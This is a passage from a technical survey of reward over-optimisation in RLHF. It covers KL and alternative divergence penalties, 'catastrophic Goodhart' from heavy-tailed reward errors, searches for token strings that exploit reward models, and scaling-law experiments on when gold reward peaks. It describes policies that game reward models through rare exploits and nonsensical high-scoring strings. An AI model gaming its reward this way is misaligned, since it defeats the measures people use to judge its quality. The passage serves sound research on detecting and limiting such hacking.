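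A larger $\beta$ doesn't solve the problem. With $\beta = 100$ and the power law, the policy in the third row incurs a penalty of 0.015 for its gain of 20. The normalising constant $Z$, an average of $e^{r/\beta}$, is infinite for every $\beta$, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist and the penalised objective has no maximum.

A second theorem shows that, for light-tailed rewards, a finite divergence allows only a finite gain, and that this gain approaches zero as the divergence does. The sub-Gaussian bound that the budget view relies on is a special case of this theorem.

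These two results concern distributions of rewards. A third theorem shows that a policy choosing tokens can carry out the construction, assuming that each choice appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. The construction multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so by the chain rule the divergence between the two models is no larger than that between their reward distributions. A language model can produce the new distribution because any distribution over finished texts corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities.

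If the error is heavy-tailed and utility is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward at vanishing KL, while their utility is no higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The name suggests more damage than the theorem proves. In the example with a threshold of 10,000, all but one in every 1,000 responses are about as good as before, and someone who reads 100 responses has a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual. The harm the policy does depends on what the remaining response contains.

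### When a looser penalty increases utility

A fourth theorem supports the budget view. If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then lowering $\beta$ towards zero raises the best policy's average utility without limit. The weight $e^{U/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, so when error and utility are independent, the best policy reweights utility exactly as it would if the reward had no error. If utility has a standard normal distribution, its average under the best policy is $1/\beta$, which is 2 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 10 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, the average error rises four times as fast as average utility. Most of the gain in proxy reward is then error, but utility still increases.

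The theorem as printed is too broad. It omits the independence condition, which Kwa and colleagues supply in their discussion, and it fails for tails that fall exactly exponentially, although these are light under their definition. If utility is standard normal and the error has the tail $e^{-t}$, then as $\beta$ falls to 1, the average error goes to infinity while average utility rises only to 1. Below $\beta = 1$ there is no best policy. The claim is safe when the tails fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do.

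Heavy-tailed errors also make filtering less effective when a developer keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually returns the average utility of the remaining responses to that of the base model, because a very high score nearly always comes from an extreme error on an ordinary response. If the tails are light enough, average utility instead grows without limit as the threshold rises. A better measure of distance can therefore limit how much a policy gains from errors, but it can't make a high score evidence of a good response.

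If error depends on utility, the result can fail even when all the tails are light. In one of the paper's examples, utility is standard normal, and the reward model is exact except on middling responses, those with utility between −1 and 1, where it adds mean-zero normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The reward model is unbiased at every level of quality, yet middling responses with large positive errors score above 6 over a million times as often as excellent responses do. The paper says that as the threshold rises, the average utility of the responses scoring above it approaches zero. It actually approaches 1, because a high threshold favours the best of the middling responses, but with either limit, raising the threshold eventually stops improving utility.

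Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, because responses with large errors may have features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used Llama 7B-chat to generate 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens, and Starling's scores for these were approximately normal. On 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the Llama result more weight because a chat model is a more realistic reference than random tokens.

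A sample of 16,000 responses reveals little about events rarer than one in 16,000, so the team also searched for token strings that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's responses, and Llama gave it a log-probability of −1,339.7. A policy that writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama has a divergence of

$$0.01 \times (\log 0.01 + 1339.7) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

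and gains $0.01 \times (2.24 + 0.33) \approx 0.026$ in average reward. (The paper's formulas reverse a sign in each calculation, though its results are right.) At over 500 nats per unit of reward, this is a very poor exploit. A filter with the same divergence would keep the best of about 630,000 responses.

These results are evidence against heavy tails in Starling, but the search maximised the score alone. It could have missed a string that scored slightly lower but was far more likely under Llama, which a policy could exploit at a much smaller KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they searched a small part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. They also measured the reward, not its error, though they argue that a light-tailed reward with heavy-tailed error would be unusual.

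### Bounded rewards and the limits of training

If rewards are bounded, the gain possible at a given KL divergence is bounded too. For example, if every reward lies between 0 and 10, a divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the average by at most 0.71. Any model with a limited context length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded in principle, but a bound far above the usual scores gives no practical protection. Clipping rewards to a smaller range does protect against large gains, and many newer training recipes already have this protection because they give a reward of 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one.

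But clipping can itself make the reward wrong. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Profits are heavy-tailed, so clipping can give a large loss and a ruinous one the same reward. This objection is weaker for scores of chat responses, since people rarely consider one answer thousands of times better than another. Bounds also leave smaller exploits in place. In the earlier example, a reward model gives one response in a million 10 points too many. Its error is bounded, but one nat of divergence can still add 0.95 points to the average error.

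Kwa and colleagues also point out that training may not find these policies, even though they exist, because reinforcement learning reinforces responses that the model has sampled. Suppose the base model has a one in 100 million chance of producing a response with a reward above 10,000. Two million samples, as many as Ziegler and colleagues used, would then have a 2% chance of including one. Training could still approach such responses in steps, because the same two million samples would include about 200 with rewards above 100, and reinforcing those might make more extreme ones more likely. When the objective is the reward minus a KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, which could allow utility to grow as well.

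They are more worried about a run that holds the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller did. Once the policy exploits a heavy-tailed error, making the exploit more extreme increases the proxy reward more than improving ordinary responses does. Training then favours letting quality fall back and using the whole divergence allowance on the exploit. They argue this from a simple model with three adjustable quantities and offer no experiment to support it.

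### Chi-squared penalties

The most developed alternative replaces the logarithm of the likelihood ratio with the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

In the power-law example above, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 in every row of the table, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. Moving the exploit to rarer and more extreme responses therefore does not reduce a chi-squared penalty.

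By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward error can change by at most $s\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $s$ is the error's standard deviation under the reference model and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. If one response in a million scores 10 points too high, $s$ is 0.01, so a chi-squared divergence of 1 limits the extra error to 0.01 points. The bound requires only finite variance, which many heavy-tailed distributions have. The power law $1/t^2$ has infinite variance, so unlimited gains are still possible in theory for that reward. Large gains would be very hard to achieve, since gaining 20 points at a chi-squared divergence of 1 would take rewards near $10^{88}$.

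Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee about the true reward. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference model's behaviour, and measure each gain $\Delta$ in standard deviations under the reference. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof separates the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a policy can gain on the remainder. With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, a policy that gains 1.8 standard deviations on the proxy must gain at least 0.75 on the true reward. If it gains only 1 on the proxy, the lower bound is negative and guarantees no improvement. A developer can calculate this bound after training, but needs trustworthy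 ratings of the reference model's responses to estimate the correlation $\rho$. If a rare error is missing from those ratings, the estimate is too high. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, explains that a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

The experimental advantage of chi-squared over KL is small for language models. In Laidlaw and colleagues' runs, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, the median true reward was 16.94 with the best chi-squared coefficient and 16.81 with the best KL coefficient. The difference of 0.13 is less than the standard deviation of the KL runs across five random seeds, 0.27. Both penalties prevented most of the damage from training without a penalty, which gave a true reward of 9.16, against 16.37 for the base model.

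Their tests on simulated control problems suggest that where the developer measures the divergence can matter more than whether it is chi-squared or KL. An agent that gives a simulated diabetes patient slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its choices, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising the divergence between the situations the two policies reach, instead of between their choices, worked much better there with either measure. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot's single response but may differ for an agent that acts over many steps. To compare situations for such an agent, the developer has to train another network to estimate how often each policy reaches each situation.

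A chi-squared penalty has another drawback for long responses, because likelihood ratios multiply over tokens. In the earlier example, where a model shifts every 50/50 choice between two words to 57/43, a 1,000-token response has a KL divergence of about 10 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 270 million, even though no reader would notice the shift. Estimates of the chi-squared divergence are also noisy, because rare samples with huge ratios dominate the average.

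*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to DPO. Its method, χPO, replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the likelihood ratio, and clips extreme values. This corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy under the combined penalty makes no response more than $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as the base model does, up to a constant factor. Under KL alone, the limit is $e^{R/\beta}$. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the limit is about 21 under the combined penalty, ignoring the constant, and about 485 million under KL alone.

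Their main theorem compares the learned policy with any other policy $\pi'$. If the developer chooses $\beta$ suitably, the learned policy falls short of $\pi'$ in true reward by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\pi'/\pi_{\text{ref}}]}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of human comparisons. The constant depends on the range of rewards and the number of policies under consideration. The average ratio is 1 for the reference itself and 64 for the tuned model in the first section's example, so the bound requires 64 times as many comparisons to match that model. DPO's guarantee instead depends on the least well-covered policy the network could represent, even if nobody wants that policy. Huang and colleagues therefore describe χPO as provably robust to over-optimisation.

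That guarantee covers errors from having too few comparisons. It assumes that people's choices follow the true reward through the Bradley–Terry formula, so it doesn't protect against a mistake that all the labellers share. Its constant also grows as $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 at $R = 5$, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to find the best $\beta$ from data.

### Rényi divergences

Rényi divergences form a family that contains KL as a limiting case. For an order $\alpha$ above 1,

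$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right]$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it is $\log(1 + \chi^2)$, and as the order goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. Higher orders give more weight to the responses whose probability has risen most. The logarithm is taken after averaging, so the values stay manageable for long texts. For example, a model that shifts every 50% choice to 57% has an order-2 divergence of 19.4 nats over 1,000 tokens.

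At order 3, rarer exploits in the table require a larger divergence, from 5.8 nats in the first row to 12.7 in the last. Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz, gives a limit on the average reward even for the power law $1/t^2$. A KL divergence of 1 nat allows the average reward to be arbitrarily high, but with an order-3 divergence of 1 nat it can't exceed 4.9, compared with 2 under the reference model.

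*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the gain in proxy reward when the reward's tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$ for some positive $K$ and $\theta$. This includes heavy tails, where $\theta$ is below 1, but excludes power laws. At a Rényi divergence $D$, the gain is at most a constant multiple of $(D + \text{constant})^{1/\theta}$, plus another constant. The bound rules out unlimited gains, but it is too loose for choosing a budget because it stays above zero even when the two models are identical. It also applies only to the proxy reward, so a gain within the bound could still be mostly error.

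The best policy under a Rényi cap weights each response by a power of how far its reward exceeds some threshold, and gives zero probability to any response below it. The policy therefore drops low-scoring kinds of response completely, whereas the tilted distribution keeps some of each. A developer who wants to preserve the base model's variety might object, particularly if the reward model wrongly gives some useful responses low scores.

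Zhang and colleagues made the reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. At the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, so the order of responses stays the same but the highest scores dominate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for up to 1,500 steps and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off.

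They also tested an attack on a current open reward model. The policy's tokens go directly to the reward model without the prompt, so nonsensical strings can earn very high scores. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail, and a separate reward model's ratings rose and then fell. Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 reduced both effects. These tests are useful for showing what happens if tails are heavy, but they give little indication of how often such rewards occur in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues also kept $\beta$ at 1 for every order. Since a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two models, the Rényi runs had a stronger penalty as well as a different one. A KL run with a larger $\beta$ would be a fairer comparison.

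### Penalties that follow the reward model's reliability

KL, chi-squared and Rényi penalties depend only on the two models' probabilities, so they penalise a new response equally whether or not the reward model scores it accurately. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes penalising only responses unlike the reward model's training data. Its method trains a model to predict the next token in that data. A token is unsupported if this model gives it zero probability in its context, and a response is unsupported if it contains any such token. During reinforcement learning, unsupported tokens receive the lowest possible value, while supported tokens keep their ordinary values.

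To check whether this division is useful, Dai and colleagues compared responses from a training run with responses from the initial model. The proxy agreed with the gold reward model on 75.91% of pairs when the response was supported and on 58.10% when it was not, which is little better than guessing. Unsupported responses also became more common as training continued. In theory, their method improves the policy at every step until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

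That optimum is best according to the reward model, which disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the supported pairs. The method allows unlimited movement among supported responses, so it does nothing about a preference for long answers if long answers are common in the data. A neural network also gives nearly every token a positive probability, so a developer has to choose how small a probability counts as zero. A bad choice could allow exploits or forbid useful new wording.

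Another approach lowers the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who can change the distribution of possible rewards for a response but pays a KL cost for doing so. The worst case is

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

which equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ when the possible rewards are normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A large $\beta$ gives the plain average over several reward models, and a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest score that any of them assigns.

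This reverses a problem with the Bayesian treatment of an uncertain reward, in which a response equally likely to deserve 5 or −1 has the same weight at $\beta = 1$ as one known to deserve 4.3. In the worst-case version, the uncertain response is worth −0.31. The formula for normally distributed rewards would give −2.5, which is below both possible rewards, so it can be too pessimistic when the uncertainty isn't normal.

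The approach works well against a mistake that only one reward model makes. If one of five models gives a response 10,000 and the others give it 0, the average is 2,000 but the worst-case reward at $\beta = 1$ is 0.22. If all five give it 10,000, they don't disagree, so there is no penalty. The developer needs several reward models, or one that estimates its own uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues note that with five models the estimated variance is typically wrong by about 71%. Their results are purely theoretical, and they recommend quantiles instead of exponential averages when the uncertainty is heavy-tailed.

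### Closeness to an imitator of a trusted policy

A distance penalty also depends on the quality of its reference. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) attribute the success of KL penalties in language models partly to good reference models. For control problems without a good reference policy, they repair the reward instead. People compare the trained policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and a network learns from these comparisons to correct the reward, mainly where it was too high.

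*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a reference model trained to imitate trustworthy people can be a poor substitute for them. The model learns from a finite number of examples, which can't establish that the people would never do something they haven't done yet, so it gives unprecedented behaviour some probability. A policy can then adopt that behaviour at a finite KL divergence from the model, even if its divergence from the people is infinite.

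Suppose an imitator has seen a million examples, none of which contains a particular harmful action. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives the action a probability of about one in a million. A policy that takes the action 10% of the time then has a KL divergence of 1.06 nats from the imitator, and one that always takes it has a divergence of 13.8 nats. Ten times as many examples without the action would raise the second figure by only 2.3 nats.

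Cohen and colleagues make the argument using algorithmic information theory, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. When a Bayesian imitator has little evidence, it gives more probability to simpler behaviour, which may include ways of earning reward that no trusted person would use. They acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but they fine-tuned a language model and found signs that it may matter in practice.

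Switching to chi-squared or Rényi divergence would increase the penalty for the unprecedented action, but the penalty would still be finite because the imitator gives the action a positive probability. In the example, the policy that takes the action 10% of the time has a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000 from the imitator, so a tight limit would rule it out. But the same limit would apply to good responses that are equally rare in the examples, since the imitator's probabilities can be equally low for things people would refuse to do and things they haven't yet had occasion to do.

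## Whether KL distance predicts when over-optimisation begins

Theorems about KL and alternative measures describe the worst a policy could do at a given divergence, but developers also want to know what ordinary training does. If the gold reward always peaked at roughly the same number of nats, they could stop there without measuring quality directly. The experiment by Gao and colleagues made KL the standard horizontal axis for studying this question. Their gold-reward curves were smooth and had a clear peak, but its position depended on the reward model, the amount of preference data and the optimisation method.

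### The experiment and its two curves

Locating a peak takes many quality judgements, so the team used a gold reward model instead of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response it scored higher. The team kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained the proxies on the rest. The two smallest proxies did little better than chance, so the team left them out. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-$n$ or PPO. In the main PPO runs, they measured the KL divergence but did not penalise it.

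They set the initial policy's average gold reward to zero and wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the measurements, with different values for each method and proxy. This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient, which is also written $\beta$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold reward rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it start falling at a smaller KL distance.

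Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, not by deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixes this, but that version predicted later measurements much worse.

The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

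$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(One of the paper's captions gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Dividing each formula by its peak value removes the constants and gives the share of the best possible gain that remains at other divergences.

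| KL as a multiple of its value at the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1/2 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 8 | −234% | −11% |

The peaks are broad, so a developer who stops at half or twice the ideal KL divergence loses less than a fifth of the maximum gain. Stopping too early is much safer than stopping too late. A quarter of the ideal KL divergence still gives at least three quarters of the maximum gain, whereas four times the ideal leaves best-of-$n$ no better than the initial policy.

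The peak for reinforcement learning is hard to locate from early measurements because the formula for it has $\beta$ inside an exponential. With $\alpha = 1$, the peak is at 106 nats if $\beta = 0.30$ and at 403 nats if $\beta = 0.25$. If the true value is 0.30, an estimate of 0.25 is 17% too low and puts the predicted peak at nearly four times the true divergence. By that point, the model would have lost about a third of the gain it had at the true peak. For best-of-$n$, the same error raises the predicted divergence by only 44%.

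### How well the curves predicted new measurements

The team chose the formula for best-of-$n$ after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the new gold rewards well. This is better evidence than a close fit to existing data, though the new measurements extended the range of $d$ by only 30%. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants to the early part of each curve and compared the result with the later part, which is a weaker test because they had already seen the whole curves when they chose the formula.

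The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 1,000 it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and among 30,000 it was a pothole, with 0.55. The gold reward model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it is itself unreliable, at least on riddles.

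The proxy scores were harder to predict than the gold scores. They rose roughly in proportion to $d$, but no formula fitted well enough to extrapolate. This matters because a developer can see the proxy score throughout training but usually can't afford to measure the gold reward. To use the curves, a developer needs enough gold measurements to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for their reward model and method.

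### Reward models, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave higher peaks in gold reward. For best-of-$n$, both constants changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy, and $\beta$ fell as size increased. By the formula for the peak, even a modest fall in $\beta$ allows a much larger divergence before the gold reward starts to fall.

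More preference data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no comparably simple pattern in the constants. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. Compared with one pass over 2,000 comparisons, four passes over the same data did not improve the gold score, but one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

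The policy's size had little effect on over-optimisation. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The team tested only these two sizes.

They explain the two constants by separating two kinds of error. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting high proxy scores selects partly for noise. The share of each gain that is real is

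$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

Like other independent, light-tailed errors, this noise can't make the gold reward fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* connects the share lost to noise with $\alpha$, and attributes most of the later fall, and hence $\beta$, to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that $\beta$ is smaller for larger reward models, but the experiment did not test it separately.

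### The same KL under different methods

Reinforcement learning reached the same gold reward as best-of-$n$ at a much larger KL divergence, and it also began to over-optimise at a larger divergence. Best-of-$n$ samples every answer from the initial policy, whereas PPO changes the policy at each step. Without a KL penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

A KL limit based on one method is therefore a poor guide for the other. A limit based on the best-of-$n$ peak would stop PPO long before PPO reached its own peak, while a limit based on PPO might never affect best-of-$n$, since even 60,000 samples produce a KL divergence of only 10 nats.

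Gao and colleagues point out that the number of nats can't measure the amount of optimisation, because some changes increase KL without affecting either reward. Suppose the initial policy chooses evenly between two equally good words at 20 points in a response, and the trained policy always picks the first. This adds 13.9 nats, more than the divergence of best-of-60,000 sampling, but makes the response no better or worse for readers. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour greatly while adding very little KL.

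The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but it eventually reached a higher peak gold reward. Proxy reward may therefore be a better scale than KL for comparing methods that optimise the same reward model.

Two reinforcement-learning algorithms can differ less than PPO and best-of-$n$ do. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compares its own algorithm with PPO on summarisation and dialogue, and the two reached very similar rewards at each divergence. These rewards came from the reward model used in training, so they can't show whether the gold rewards would also have been similar.

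### A penalty that acted like early stopping

On the budget view, a KL penalty should improve a run by favouring changes that bring the most reward per nat. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies with several KL coefficients, using a reward model of the same size. At the same KL, runs with a penalty had higher proxy rewards than runs without one, but their gold rewards were no higher, so none of the extra proxy reward was real improvement.

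With a strong enough penalty, the divergence and the gold reward both eventually levelled off. A run without a penalty reached about the same gold reward at that divergence, then continued to larger divergences. Stopping that run at the earlier point would have given equally good results, so the team compares the penalty to early stopping. Because the penalty only widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, they set it to zero in their other experiments.

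They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. PPO also discourages large changes from a recent version of the policy, which slows the divergence from the initial policy. They don't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. The result therefore applies to adding a penalty to a well-tuned PPO run, and may not apply to an algorithm that lets the policy change more abruptly.

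Lambert disagrees, writing that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, although training may take more steps to reach that KL. That may hold in some settings, but in this experiment the gold reward depended only on the KL reached, whatever the penalty.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found over-optimisation in DPO even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 human comparisons. They tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared or a hinge loss. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven values of the KL coefficient in the loss. They used GPT-4 to judge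 how often each model's summary was better than the one in the dataset, and used this win rate in place of the gold reward.

For all three methods, the win rate generally rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With weak regularisation, most of the largest models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence grew. A smaller test with a different model, Gemma2-2b, on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue showed the same pattern.

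The reinforcement-learning formula, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form used for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The results support using $d$, the square root of KL, as the horizontal scale, but they don't show which formula is right. Neither can hold at very large divergences, because both eventually fall without limit and a win rate can't go below zero. The evaluation used only 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and small differences between neighbouring points mean little.

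Model size mattered much more here than in the PPO experiments. At the same KL coefficient, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest model over-optimised less, and hardly at all with IPO. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues, who varied the policy and the reward model separately. In DPO the policy is also an implicit reward model, so a larger policy may resist over-optimisation for the same reason a larger reward model does.

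For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so they were of little help in finding the peak. The KL divergence was more informative, and its direction didn't seem to matter much. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they plotted win rates against an approximation to the forward KL.

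They trace the problem to responses that appear in none of the comparisons, which the DPO loss does not directly constrain. They trained a small network on a single preference in a toy problem with few enough possible sequences to track them all. The network often moved much of its probability to sequences outside the data, and the probability of even the preferred sequence could fall.

The divergence at the peak also depends on the training objective. When the team added a correction to stop DPO from favouring long summaries, the curve changed but still had a peak. At small divergences, the corrected model had lower win rates than the standard one. A developer who changes the objective may therefore have to find the peak again.

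### How much divergence the preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address the relationship with data that the 2022 experiment left unclear. In their theoretical model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suit any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the average gain in gold reward is at most

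$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first term in the minimum is the square-root limit. The second follows because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so even a perfect learner can at best pick the best of those $2pM$. On average, the highest of $N$ normally distributed rewards is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the mean, which gives the logarithm in the second term.

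According to this model, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by about 2.3 nats, and a larger divergence could not increase the maximum gain. The formula can't give the budget itself, because nobody knows $p$ for real prompts. The model also predicts that the gain levels off rather than falls, so it doesn't explain why too much optimisation makes responses worse. And it assumes that rewards are independent, whereas real reward models generalise from the responses they were trained on to others.

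The experiment used newer models than the 2022 one. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the team found the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ could reach with up to 8,192 samples, a KL distance of about 8 nats. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, this peak grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99.2% of the variation. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two fitted almost equally well for that proxy. Growth proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fitted far worse.

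The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise to the labels, though the fit was less close, and when they replaced best-of-$n$ with samples reweighted towards the tilted distribution. They did not train a policy, and they fitted the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that gains grow slowly with data than that the recommended budget is right.

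### Repeated rounds of feedback

Gao and colleagues also extended their formula, without testing it, to training in rounds, with new comparisons and a new reward model in each. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and each round follows the original curve from its own starting point, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

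The peak then comes at $k$ times the distance, or $k^2$ times the KL, and is $k$ times as high. Four rounds would quadruple the best gain if the constants stayed the same in every round and the distances added up. The team expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with much smaller models: a policy of 410 million parameters and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold scores, and most settings had eight runs with different random seeds. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed to negative values when the KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences, although some over-optimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

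The best approach was to restart from the original supervised model each round and train the reward model on the comparisons from every round so far. The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, which worked badly. Policies that had over-optimised in one round recovered poorly in the next, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The rounds were long enough for each policy to pass its peak gold reward, so these results don't test the formula directly. But they suggest that extra rounds help mainly by improving the reward model, and that a developer should stop each round early or discard its policy.

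### Language models as judges, and human ratings

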